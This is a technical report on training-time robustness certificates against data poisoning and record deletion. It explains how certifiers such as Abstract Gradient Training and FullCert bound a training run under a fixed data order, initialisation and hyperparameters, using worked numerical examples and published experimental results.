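# Fixed data order, fixed initialisation and fixed hyperparameters in training-time robustness certificates

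## What a training-time certificate claims, and for which training run

A training-time certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained model, or one of its predictions, would keep a stated property even if the training data had differed within stated limits. Such proofs are needed because developers scrape data from the web or collect it from users. An outsider may have tampered with part of it, and people may later ask developers to remove their records.

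*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute, presents a recent general framework for computing these proofs. The method follows one training run step by step and bounds all the effects that changed data could have had on it. To do this, it holds several features of the run constant. How far the certificate applies outside that run depends on those fixed features.

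### Training in batches

The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent. The model has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers, or labels, in the training data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, then does it again. Since a gradient over the whole dataset is expensive, the program usually takes a small group of samples, a batch, at each step:

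θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the samples i in batch t.

Here α is the learning rate, b is the number of samples in the batch, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one sample with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The program stops after T steps, and the final θ is the trained model.

The formula cannot run on data alone. It also needs a data order (the list of sample positions that go into each batch), an initialisation (the starting parameters θ₀) and hyperparameters, the training choices that gradient descent does not itself learn, such as α, b and T. Developers pick the hyperparameters. The program normally draws the order and the initialisation from a pseudo-random generator, which a single number, the seed, determines. These ingredients together are the run settings, and training is a function of them as much as of the dataset D:

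trained parameters = M(D; order, initialisation, hyperparameters).

Papers in this field use shorter notation. In *FullCert*, a certifier built on similar ideas, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) write training as A(D), a function of the data only. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the predecessor of the 2025 framework, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) write M(f, θ′, D), where f is the model's architecture and θ′ its starting parameters. Each formula specifies a single model only if A or M already fixes everything else that affects the result. The longer notation is clumsier, but it shows these settings explicitly.

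### Changes to the data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training samples to ruin a model or plant a particular behaviour in it. Sosnin and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cause misclassifications chosen by the attacker. Non-malicious changes to the data also matter. Data-protection law gives people a right to have their records deleted, and machine unlearning attempts to remove a record's influence from a model trained on it. Privacy researchers study what would have happened if one person's record had been replaced with someone else's.

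A perturbation model, T(D), covers all these cases in one notation. It is the set of all datasets that can result from permitted changes to the original dataset D. The 2025 framework has three main kinds:

- Bounded change: up to n samples change, each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Flipping the labels of a few samples is a special case.
- Removal: up to n samples disappear.
- Replacement: up to n samples make way for arbitrary new ones.

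Nobody can check these sets by retraining on each dataset in them. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to remove ten samples from a dataset of 3,000, and allowing bounded changes to real-valued inputs gives infinitely many datasets.

### Changed inputs and changed training data

Certification was first applied to trained models with fixed parameters, where the certifier tries to prove that no small change to a test input changes the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) explain in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that in training-time certification the parameters vary instead, over everything that training could have produced from any permitted dataset.

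Lorenz and colleagues give two reasons why certifying training is harder than certifying a finished model. An attacker can alter many training samples at once, rather than a single input. The computation is also much deeper, because training involves many forward and backward passes through the network instead of one forward pass. Certifying a single forward pass is already NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

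The two problems can also occur together. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden trigger through the training data and then presents it to the trained model, so a proof against the attack has to cover changes to the training data and the test input jointly. FullCert does this by requiring every possible trained model to classify every permitted version of the test input correctly.

### The certificate as a formula

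Write r for the run settings and r₀ for the settings of the run in question. If P is the property of interest, the certificate is the statement

for every D′ in T(D), P holds of M(D′; r₀).

The phrase "for every" governs the datasets and nothing else. The settings r₀ stand outside it.

Sosnin and colleagues also state the problem as a maximisation. They choose a quantity J that measures how bad the outcome is, for instance the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, and seek its largest value over all models that training can produce from T(D). If that value does not exceed a threshold, P holds. The exact maximum can be computed only for the simplest models. The certifier therefore takes the reachable set, meaning all parameter values that training can produce from the datasets in T(D), encloses it in a larger set Θ of simpler shape, and checks P on all of Θ.

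This explains what kind of answer to expect. A certifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and complete if it proves the property whenever the property is true. Enclosing the reachable set keeps soundness, since whatever holds throughout Θ holds in the part of it that training can reach. It gives up completeness: P may fail only at points of Θ to which no permitted dataset leads. A failed attempt at certification therefore leaves open whether the model is vulnerable or the bound is just loose. (The same authors reserve the word "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and use "certification" for sound but incomplete ones.)

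Two choices of P are common in this literature. For a test input x with true label y, the prediction is certified correct if every parameter value in Θ gives y. It is certified stable if every parameter value in Θ gives the same prediction as the nominal run, which uses the unchanged dataset, whether or not that prediction is correct. A certified-correct prediction is also certified stable, because Θ contains the nominal parameters. A certified-stable prediction is certified correct if the nominal prediction is correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test samples whose predictions are certified correct.

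Stability is the weaker property but often the more useful one. Suppose an attacker has already tampered with the developer's dataset D, by bounded changes or replacements within the budget n. Both kinds of change are reversible, so the clean dataset is also in T(D). A certified-stable prediction is therefore the same one that training on the clean data with the same run settings would have given.

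### The three assumptions

Sosnin and colleagues are explicit about that proviso. Before they introduce their algorithm they impose three assumptions:

1. Fixed data ordering: training processes the samples in the same sequence on the nominal and the perturbed datasets.
2. Fixed parameter initialization: training starts from the same parameters on both.
3. Fixed training hyperparameters: changes to the data have no effect on choices like the learning rate, the size of the batches or how many steps training takes.

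They do this to isolate the effect of changed data. If two models were trained on different data, with different shuffles and different starting points, a gap between them could come from any of the three. They warn that the certificates are valid only under these assumptions. A footnote adds that the assumptions can be relaxed within the framework, but that this requires more computation and makes the certificates less tight. The footnote doesn't quantify either effect.

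The first two assumptions compare a pair of runs, while the third rules out altered data affecting the settings, as would happen if a developer tuned the learning rate on that data. In the notation above, all three mean that r₀ does not change as D′ ranges over T(D). For the random part, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, who build on the framework, assume that any algorithmic randomness is "realized and fixed independently of S", where S is the training set.

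This limit on scope matters in practice for unlearning. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a model with stability certificates for all its queries could stay online while deletion requests come in, as long as there are fewer than n of them, because retraining without those records would not change its answers. The proof covers retraining that reuses the original data order, initialisation and hyperparameters. A developer who deletes the records and retrains with a new random seed may get different answers even though the certificate is correct.

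### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A very small case is enough to show how much can hang on the settings. Let the model be a single number θ that starts at 0. There are two samples, A and B, both with label 4. The loss is ½(θ − y)², the learning rate is ½, each batch holds one sample, and training makes one pass over the data. Each step then moves θ halfway towards the current label, and the final value is

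θ = ¼ · (label of the first sample) + ½ · (label of the second sample).

On the unchanged data this gives 3 in either order. Suppose that A comes from an untrusted source, so T(D) allows A's label to be anything from 0 to 4 while B's stays at 4, and let P be the property that θ is at least 1.5. If A comes first, θ never falls below 2, so P holds for every permitted dataset. If A comes second, θ can fall to 1, so P fails. A certificate for P is therefore true only of the run that sees A first, even though both runs produce the same model on the unchanged data.

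The table compares four different claims, where R is a stated set of run settings and δ is a small probability of failure. The last column applies each claim to the two-sample case, where A comes first in the actual run and R contains both orders.

| Claim | Statement | Two-sample case |
|---|---|---|
| This run | For every D′ in T(D), P holds of M(D′; r₀) | True |
| Every run | For every r in R and every D′ in T(D), P holds of M(D′; r) | False |
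| Most random runs | For r drawn at random from R, with probability at least 1 − δ, P holds of M(D′; r) for every D′ in T(D) | True only if δ is at least ½ |
| The attacker's run | P holds of M(D′; r) for any D′ in T(D) and any r that the attacker can bring about | False if the attacker can set the order |

Under its three assumptions, Abstract Gradient Training proves the claim about this run. That claim implies none of the others unless the set of other settings contains only r₀. The much stronger claim about every run implies the claim about most random runs for any δ, and it implies the claim about this run if r₀ belongs to R.

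It is also equivalent to the claim about the attacker's run whenever the attacker can bring about exactly the settings in R, because a statement about every setting in R holds no matter who picks the setting. In practice, the settings the attacker can bring about may differ from those in R. For example, R might contain every shuffle that the developer's program can produce, while an attacker who controls data loading could feed in the same sample at every step. The program would never produce that order, so a proof for every shuffle in R does not cover that attacker.

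A guarantee that holds for most random runs may not hold for the run that actually took place. It is certain to cover that run only if δ, the probability that the guarantee fails, is smaller than the probability of any single setting. With two equally likely orders, for example, a guarantee that holds with probability above 50% must cover both. Ten samples in batches of one have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if all are equally likely, δ must be below about one in 3.6 million.

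A weaker guarantee about random runs puts "for every D′" outside the probability, so that for each permitted dataset separately, P holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the attacker in the example could instead alter either label, but only one of them, an alteration chosen before the order is drawn would break P only if the altered sample came second, so P would hold with probability at least ½. Yet for each order, the dataset that alters whichever sample comes second breaks P, so the probability that P holds for all permitted datasets at once is zero. Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy in data analysis, takes the weaker form, because it compares the output probabilities of a randomised procedure on two datasets fixed before the random draw.

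Lorenz and colleagues call their guarantees deterministic, in contrast to those of methods such as BagFlip, which trains an ensemble of models and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. The term adds to the confusion because a deterministic guarantee can still concern a single training run. "Deterministic" describes how certain the proof is.

### Knowing the settings and choosing them

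Although these papers make three assumptions that fix the run settings, they also let the attacker know a great deal about the run. The 2025 framework assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the training process, including the architecture, initialisation, data and hyperparameters. The 2024 paper by Sosnin and colleagues also lists the data ordering.

The certificate still holds if the attacker knows r₀. Knowing r₀ helps the attacker find the most damaging dataset in T(D), but the certificate already covers every dataset in T(D), and this knowledge neither enlarges that set nor changes r₀. For example, if a developer publishes the training script and its seed, someone who contributes data can run the script, work out which batch their sample will land in, and craft the sample accordingly. To choose the settings in the developer's own copy, they would need access to the training machine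 or some way for the data to influence the settings, and the assumptions exclude both.

The two-sample case shows the difference between knowing the data order and choosing it. If the attacker can change only A's label and A comes first, knowing the order doesn't help, but an attacker who can choose the order puts A second and succeeds. If the attacker can change either label, knowing the order is enough, because changing the label of whichever sample comes second always succeeds. A sound certifier would therefore not certify either order in this case.

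An attacker who does not know the data order is weaker, but a certificate for one fixed run is no tighter against such an attacker. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the attacker has no access to the order and the poisoned samples are spread uniformly over the batches, a statistical bound on the number of poisoned samples in any one batch can replace the worst case. The result is less conservative, but it is a probabilistic guarantee and therefore a different claim from the one their three assumptions support.

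## How a certifier carries bounds through a training run

Abstract Gradient Training repeats a training run but keeps an interval bound, a lower and an upper limit, for each parameter instead of a single value. Together, these limits form a box. At each step, the certifier works out how far changed data could have pushed every parameter and adjusts the box to match. The box after the last step is the set Θ on which it checks the property.

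Soundness follows by induction over the steps. Suppose the box after step t − 1 contains every parameter value that any permitted dataset could have produced by then. If the bounds on the next update hold for every point in that box and every permitted version of the next batch, the new box contains every parameter value that training can reach after step t. The claim is true at the start because the first box contains only the initial parameters.

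### The algorithm line by line

The listing for the interval version of the method has twelve lines. Its inputs include the data order, which Sosnin and colleagues write as a list of index sets, where I⁽ᵗ⁾ holds the positions of the samples in batch t. Every run setting enters at a specific line.

| Line | What the algorithm does | Run setting that enters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sets both limits of every parameter to its starting value | Initialisation |
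| 4 | Repeats the lines below for steps 1 to T | Number of steps |
| 5 | Goes through the samples whose positions are in I⁽ᵗ⁾ | Data order |
| 6 | Bounds the model's output on each sample | None |
| 7 | Bounds the gradient of the loss on each sample | None |
| 9 | Combines these into bounds on the batch average | Batch size, and the clipping level if there is one |
| 10 | Moves both limits of every parameter | Learning rate |

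The perturbation model T(D) appears only in lines 6, 7 and 9. Uncertainty therefore enters the calculation through the data alone, while the run settings pass through it as constants. (Nothing in the arithmetic forces the first box to have zero width, but the published algorithm starts from a single point.)

Line 6 sends a sample through the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights are parameters and therefore intervals, so the certifier has to multiply intervals by intervals. For this Lorenz and colleagues use a rule due to Siegfried Rump, which describes an interval by its centre m and its radius r, half its width:

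centre of A·B = m_A · m_B

radius of A·B = (|m_A| + r_A) · r_B + r_A · |m_B|

For example, the intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4] have centres 2 and 3, and both have radius 1. The rule gives their product centre 6 and radius 6, or [0, 12], while the true range is [2, 12]. The rule is sound and fast on whole matrices, but it can be loose after a single multiplication.

The non-linear function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the exact range of outputs.

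In line 7, the certifier backpropagates to bound the gradient, applying the chain rule to intervals instead of numbers. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input interval contains zero, its slope could be either, so the certifier uses the interval [0, 1]. A wider parameter box makes this happen more often, which widens the gradient bounds and, in turn, the box.

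Line 10 subtracts the scaled gradient. Writing Δ_L and Δ_U for the lower and upper bounds on the average gradient, the update is

new lower limit = old lower limit − α · Δ_U

new upper limit = old upper limit − α · Δ_L.

The largest possible gradient goes with the lower limit because it pushes the parameter down furthest.

After the last training step, the certifier passes a test input through the network, using the final box as the weights. It certifies the prediction as stable if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The 2024 version of the algorithm by Sosnin and colleagues computes the nominal run alongside the box and returns both, so the certifier has a prediction to compare against.

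An interval operation takes at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary one, and Sosnin and colleagues usually observed an overhead of less than a factor of two on the whole run. FullCert's overhead was larger. Training a small network for 100 epochs (passes over the data) took 7.6 seconds with bounds and 0.5 without. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the gap to their software library being less optimised than the standard ones. They also point out that their implementation doesn't control floating-point rounding, so the proof strictly applies only to exact arithmetic, though they expect the difference to be negligible.

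There are tighter ways to bound the individual lines. Sosnin and colleagues adapt CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input, to the case where the weights are intervals. It can help on the forward pass, but they found plain intervals better on the backward pass because linear bounds on the usual classification loss can be far looser than constant ones.

### From single gradients to the batch average

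In line 9 the certifier uses the lower and upper bounds on each sample's gradient to compute bounds on the average gradient. To account for the budget of n changed samples, Sosnin and colleagues derive a separate rule for each kind of change, rather than adding up the bounds as though every sample in the batch might have changed. Each rule treats one parameter at a time.

Suppose the gradients for some parameter in a batch of four samples are −2, 0, 1 and 3, with an average of 0.5. Let n be 1, and assume the box still has zero width, so these gradients are exact.

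When one sample is removed, the average is highest if that sample has the smallest gradient and lowest if it has the largest. The upper bound is therefore (0 + 1 + 3)/3 ≈ 1.33 and the lower bound is (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ −0.33. In general, the rule averages the b − n largest upper bounds and the b − n smallest lower bounds. The batch shrinks, but the remaining samples stay in their original batches.

Replacement is harder to bound, because a new sample can have an arbitrarily large gradient and no finite interval would contain the result. The training procedure therefore clips every component of every sample's gradient to lie between −κ and κ, for a chosen level κ. A new sample then adds between −κ and κ to the sum. With κ = 3, which leaves the four gradients above unchanged, the upper bound is (0 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.75 and the lower bound is (−2 + 0 + 1 − 3)/4 = −1. The certificate holds only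 for a model trained with the same clipping, so κ is another hyperparameter that the proof assumes is fixed.

For bounded changes, the certifier computes two sets of bounds on each gradient. One assumes the sample is intact and only the parameters vary within the box. The other also lets the sample vary, by up to ε in each input and ν in the label. The difference between the two is how much changing the sample could widen the bounds. The rule sums the bounds for intact samples and adds the n largest differences. If a change could move each of the four gradients by at most 1, the average stays between 0.25 and 0.75.

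These bounds are exact for a single parameter with known gradients. With many parameters they become loose, because the rule picks the n worst samples separately for each parameter. Suppose removing sample A raises the average gradient of one weight the most, and removing sample B does so for another. The box allows both effects at once, though no single removal causes both. According to the paper, this is a main reason why the interval method often needs large batches or few epochs to give meaningful guarantees.

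They also compared the rules on a two-dimensional toy dataset of 3,000 points. Removal gave the tightest bounds because its rule uses only gradients of samples in the batch. Replacement, which covers all the other kinds of change, gave the loosest.

### A separate budget for each batch

The perturbation model allows n changed samples in the whole dataset, but the rules above allow n in the current batch, and the certifier resets this budget at every step. This is called a per-batch budget.

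Allowing for up to n changed samples in every batch is sound. If a dataset D′ differs from D in at most n samples, then no batch drawn from D′ contains more than n changed samples, even in the worst case, where all n fall into the same batch. The certifier has therefore allowed for every sequence of batches that D′ can produce, and the final box contains the parameters trained on D′.

The certifier allows for many combinations of changes that no permitted dataset could produce. With n = 1 and two batches per epoch, it covers two changed samples instead of one. It also lets the changes differ between epochs. In a real dataset, an altered record stays the same in every epoch, but the per-batch budget allows sample 5 to be altered in the first epoch and sample 9 in the second, with sample 5 back to normal.

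The certificate also covers datasets with more than n changes in total, as long as no batch contains more than n of them. To claim this, a developer must know how the changed samples would be distributed over the batches. Without that knowledge, the guarantee covers only n changes across the whole dataset.

FullCert hardly has this problem. Its perturbation model lets every training sample change by up to ε, so there is no budget to divide among the training steps. Over a single epoch, renewing the allowance at every step gives the adversary no extra power.

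### Four samples by hand

A model with one parameter illustrates how much each simplification matters. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the four training samples have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, in that order. The loss is ½(θ − y)², the learning rate is 0.5, each batch holds one sample, and training makes a single pass over the data. The model assigns class 1 if θ exceeds 0.5 and class 0 otherwise.

The gradient of the loss is θ − y, and as in the two-sample case each step moves θ halfway towards the current label:

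new θ = θ − 0.5 · (θ − y) = ½θ + ½y.

On the unchanged data θ goes from 0 to 0, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0.625. The model assigns class 1, with a margin of 0.125 above the threshold. Written out in full, the result is

θ = y₁/16 + y₂/8 + y₃/4 + y₄/2.

Now let T(D) contain every dataset in which one label has changed by up to 0.2 in either direction. The last label has the greatest weight, ½, so a change can move θ by at most 0.1. The reachable set runs from 0.525 to 0.725, which is entirely above 0.5, so the class is certified for this run.

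A per-batch budget lets all four labels change by 0.2, since each batch contains only one label. The shifts add up to 0.2 · (1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 0.1875, which is more than the margin of 0.125. The lower end of the range falls to 0.4375, so the certificate fails even though the property is true.

### Why the box never shrinks

Plain interval arithmetic does much worse on the same four samples, for a reason that applies to every network. When one subtracts an interval B from an interval A, the smallest possible result is the bottom of A minus the top of B, and the largest is the top of A minus the bottom of B. The width of the result is the sum of the two widths. Lorenz and colleagues apply this to the training update, in which the certifier subtracts α times the gradient from the parameters:

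radius after the step = radius before the step + α · (radius of the gradient).

A radius cannot be negative, so the box never shrinks, although true reachable sets sometimes do. In the four-sample example, each step halves the distance between any two values of θ updated with the same label, so the effect of an early disturbance gradually fades.

If the label can move by up to 0.2, the radius of the gradient θ − y is the radius of θ plus 0.2, so the recursion becomes r ← 1.5r + 0.1. The table shows the three calculations through the run.

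| Step | Label | θ on unchanged data | Largest shift, one changed label | Largest shift, per-batch budget | Radius in plain interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |

The final box runs from −0.1875 to 1.4375, so it fails to certify the class by a wide margin. What went wrong is visible at step 2. The box before that step is [−0.1, 0.1], and line 10 of the algorithm gives a new lower limit of

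−0.1 − 0.5 · (0.1 − 1 + 0.2) = 0.25.

To get there, θ would have to be −0.1 when the step begins and 0.1 when the model computes the gradient. No run can do that, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ as independent. Simplifying the update to ½θ + ½y before putting in any intervals avoids the error here and brings the radius back down to 0.1875. A neural network's gradient is a complicated non-linear function of the parameters, so such a simplification is usually not available.

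The two kinds of looseness are independent, and correcting the budget alone would not be enough. Suppose we ran the interval calculation four times, letting a different single label change each time, and took the widest box. If only the last label can change, the radius is 0.1, which is exact. If only the first can change, the radius starts at 0.1 and grows by half at each of the three later steps, to 0.3375, which is still too wide to certify. The true effect of changing the first label is 0.0125, the smallest of the four, yet its interval bound is the largest.

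Lorenz and colleagues also ask when certified training stops converging. For a simplified setting in which the loss has a single optimum, they conclude that this happens once the box contains the optimum, because the gradient interval then includes both negative and positive values. Line 10 therefore moves the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every later step, even though each individual run inside the box is heading for the optimum. They conclude that fewer and smaller steps give more precise bounds.

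When training from scratch on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-circles, FullCert certified 75% of test points against changes of up to 0.001 in every input coordinate. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, it certified 60% against changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel, while guessing would be right about half the time. FullCert names over-approximation as the method's main limit.

Sosnin and colleagues got useful interval bounds at larger scale, in runs with large batches and relatively few steps, which suit the recursion. In their experiment with flipped labels on the MNIST handwritten digits, they put all 60,000 images into each batch and trained for three steps. On household electricity records, with about two million samples, they made one pass in batches of 10,000 and still obtained informative bounds on the model's error when every sample could change slightly. Both runs differ from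 common practice, where training takes many thousands of steps with small batches.

### What tighter bounds cost

The alternative to intervals is to write the training run as an optimisation problem for a solver. Each parameter at each step becomes a variable, and each line of the training program becomes an equation that the variables must satisfy. The solver then searches for the smallest and largest values that a final parameter can take.

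Some of the variables must be integers, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Each sample i has a variable sᵢ that equals 1 if the sample has changed and 0 if it hasn't, and the sum of all sᵢ may not exceed n. This states the dataset-wide budget exactly, because the same sᵢ applies at every step in which sample i appears. Other 0-or-1 variables indicate whether each neuron is active. Mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general, and this one also contains products of unknown weights and unknown activations.

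The data order and initialisation are constants here too. The index sets I⁽ᵗ⁾ determine which samples appear in each update equation, and a constraint on θ₀ fixes the initial parameters.

Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with intervals on a "half-moons" dataset of 128 points, where the attacker may flip one label. The model is a linear classifier with ten parameters on expanded inputs, trained for 14 steps with batches of 64 samples. Since there are only 128 possible flips, they could also find the true answer by retraining on every one.

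They tried several relaxations, which drop some of the requirements to make the problem easier. The resulting bounds are still sound but looser. A relaxation can let the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, replace the products with linear bounds, or do both. It can also divide the run into windows of a few steps and pass only a box from one window to the next. The table gives the width of the final box, summed over the ten parameters, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

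| Steps per window | Intervals | Both relaxed | Whole numbers relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2) | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | – | 275.4 (59.7) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (85.5) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
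| 14 (full run) | – | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

The exact program over the full run gives a width of 15.3. Retraining confirmed that this is the true width, since for each parameter some flip reaches the limit. The interval box is therefore 22 times too wide, but intervals take 2.2 seconds to compute, while the exact program takes 54 minutes.

Most of the excess width comes from information lost between steps. Solving an exact program for each step, with boxes in between, removes less than half of the excess and leaves a width of 198.5. A box can't record the relations between parameters or which label has already been flipped, so the bounds allow another label flip in each new window. Requiring whole numbers matters far more than keeping the products exact. Over the full run, relaxing the products raises the width from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing the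 whole-number requirement raises it to 201.9.

The exact program is much faster over the full run than over windows of three, five or seven steps. This is probably because the full run starts from a single point and every later value follows from the choice of flip, whereas most windows start from a wide box. Windows of seven steps gave wider bounds than windows of five, possibly because some sub-problems reached the solver's one-hour limit.

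The experiment tests the bounds more than it puts them to practical use, since with one flip among 128 labels, retraining 128 times is easier than solving any of these programs. The experiment is also tiny, and the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the product of the number of neurons, batch size and number of steps. A network with 100 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about ten million such variables.

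### Exact programs and the fixed run

*MIBP-Cert*, a NeurIPS paper by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025), takes the same route from FullCert. It replaces interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programs that keep the products of unknowns. According to Sosnin and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version, each program covers one training step. *MIBP-Cert* claims exact parameter bounds, as well as better certified accuracy and more stable training, especially for larger changes to the data. But solving each step exactly doesn't make the bounds on the whole run exact, as the first row of the half-moons table shows for a similar arrangement.

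Even the full-run program in the last row is incomplete when it certifies predictions. It finds the exact limits of each parameter separately, then checks the property on the box those limits form. Some corners of that box combine one parameter's highest value with another's lowest, and there may be no flip that produces both. In the half-moons experiment, this left a small gap between the region where certificates held and the region that was actually safe.

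In February 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the framework, closed this gap in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They put the test-time evaluation into the same program as the data changes and the training run, so the solver maximises the damage directly, for example the number of misclassified test points, without using boxes. They describe the method as the first that is both sound and complete for training-time attacks.

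The solver maintains lower and upper limits on the worst-case damage. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is an actual poisoned dataset, so the damage it does is a lower limit. The upper limit is a valid certificate even if the solver has to stop early. When the two limits meet, the worst case is known exactly. To raise the lower limit faster, an added routine swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones, retrains many candidates at once and passes any improvement to the solver. For very small budgets, up to about four flips, this routine can try every combination and find the exact worst case without the solver.

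The experiments on exact certification use only linear models and datasets of 80 to 320 training samples. On a half-moons dataset of 100 points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels. For six or more, it returned a sound certificate that may be loose. Existing incomplete methods did worse, with a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting tested. The paper attributes this to the small datasets, because one changed sample is a larger share of each batch.

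This work removes the looseness but is still restricted to one run. Sosnin and colleagues assume a fixed initialisation and a fixed data order, and they write that their guarantees "apply to a specific random seed controlling both". A poisoned sample must also take the same place in its batch as the sample it replaces. The hyperparameters are part of the training procedure that the program encodes, and the attacker can influence only the data. Sosnin and colleagues note that FullCert, MIBP-Cert and Abstract Gradient Training rely on the same assumptions.

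A failed interval certificate does not settle whether the property holds. The exact program is complete, so if it runs to the end and finds the property false, it produces a dataset that violates it. That dataset is a proven attack on a run with this data order and initialisation, but retraining with another seed could make it harmless or make a different dataset more damaging.

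## Fixed data order: what it holds constant and what certifying over many orders costs

The fixed-order assumption keeps the index set of every batch the same for all datasets in T(D), though the sample at each index may change. If sample 17 goes into batch 3 in the nominal run and an attacker rewrites it, the rewritten sample also goes into batch 3.

Apart from rounding, the sequence of samples within a batch makes no difference, because gradient descent adds their gradients. A data order therefore determines only which samples share a batch and the sequence of the batches.

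For bounded changes and replacements, the fixed-order assumption matches what a training program does. These attacks leave the number of records unchanged, so a program with the same seed draws the same order. Deleting a record changes that number, so the program may no longer draw the order the certifier assumes.

### When a record leaves the list

Under the certifier's removal rule, the affected batch shrinks and the others stay the same. A real training program would do the same only if the developer had saved each batch's index set, skipped the deleted record and divided by the smaller batch size.

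Many pipelines delete the record and cut the remaining list into consecutive batches. Every sample after the deleted record then moves up one place, so the first sample of each later batch moves into the batch before it. Training on the four samples with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 in two batches of two shows the effect, again with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0.

| Training run | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Final θ | Class |
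|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four samples | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| First sample deleted, positions kept | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First sample deleted, list closed up | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

Suppose only the owner of the first record can ask for deletion. A certificate that the predicted class is stable would then be correct under the fixed-order assumption, but a developer who deletes that record, moves the later records up one place and retrains would get the other class.

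The replacement rule can cover this kind of retraining, although this argument is original to this report and not a published result. Deleting one record leaves the earlier batches unchanged. The batch that contained the record gains the first sample of the next batch, and each later batch loses its first sample and gains the first sample of the batch after it. Every batch from the deletion onwards, except the last, therefore differs from the original by exactly one replacement. The certifier renews its budget at every step, so a budget of n = 1 allows for one replacement in every batch. If n records are deleted, and n is smaller than the batch size, at most n samples change in any batch.

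The last batch gains no replacement sample, so it ends up with b − 1 samples. Training divides the sum of their gradients by b − 1, while the replacement rule divides by b. The bound still holds because averaging b − 1 gradients gives the same result as adding one more gradient equal to their average and dividing the new sum by b. With clipping, that extra gradient lies between −κ and κ, so the replacement rule already covers it.

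Some programs discard an incomplete last batch, so a single deletion can cancel a whole training step. At the end of every epoch, the certifier would then need a box that contains both the box before that step and the box after it. Other programs join all epochs into one long stream before cutting it into batches. The deleted sample then leaves a gap in every epoch, and each gap shifts the later batches further, so by the tenth epoch a batch can differ in ten samples.

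Covering the shift in this way requires clipping and loosens the bounds. For the batch with gradients −2, 0, 1 and 3, the removal rule put the average between −0.33 and 1.33, and the replacement rule with κ = 3 put it between −1 and 1.75. A certifier written for the shift could get tighter bounds without clipping, because the incoming sample is the first sample of the next batch and the certifier can bound its gradient like any other. If that gradient is 2, one deletion anywhere in the list leaves the batch average between 0.25 and 1.5.

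None of this helps if the program reshuffles. Given N − 1 records instead of N, the same seed generally produces an unrelated permutation. A batch of 1,000 drawn from 10,000 samples then shares only about 100 samples with the original batch in the same position, so the certifier would have to allow for about 900 replacements. A developer whose program reshuffles therefore needs a certificate that covers other orders.

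Attackers who add records cause the same difficulty, because the developer has to delete the additions to recover the clean dataset, which shifts the positions of the remaining records.

### The four samples in other orders

With batches of one, as in the original version of the example, the last label has a weight of ½ in the result, and each earlier label has half the weight of the next. The four samples have 24 possible orders, which produce six label sequences, each from four orders, because two labels are 0 and two are 1. The table gives the result on unchanged data and the range of results when one label may move by up to 0.2. The model assigns class 1 if θ exceeds 0.5.

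| Labels in training order | θ on unchanged data | Range with one changed label | Can the change flip the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0875 to 0.2875 | No |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.2125 to 0.4125 | No |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0.275 to 0.475 | No |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4625 to 0.6625 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.625 | 0.525 to 0.725 | No |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | No |

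On unchanged data, θ ranges from 0.1875 to 0.75 depending on the order alone. With the label change, it ranges from 0.0875 to 0.85 over all orders. The certificate for class 1 holds for the original order but not over all orders, because half of them give class 0 even on unchanged data.

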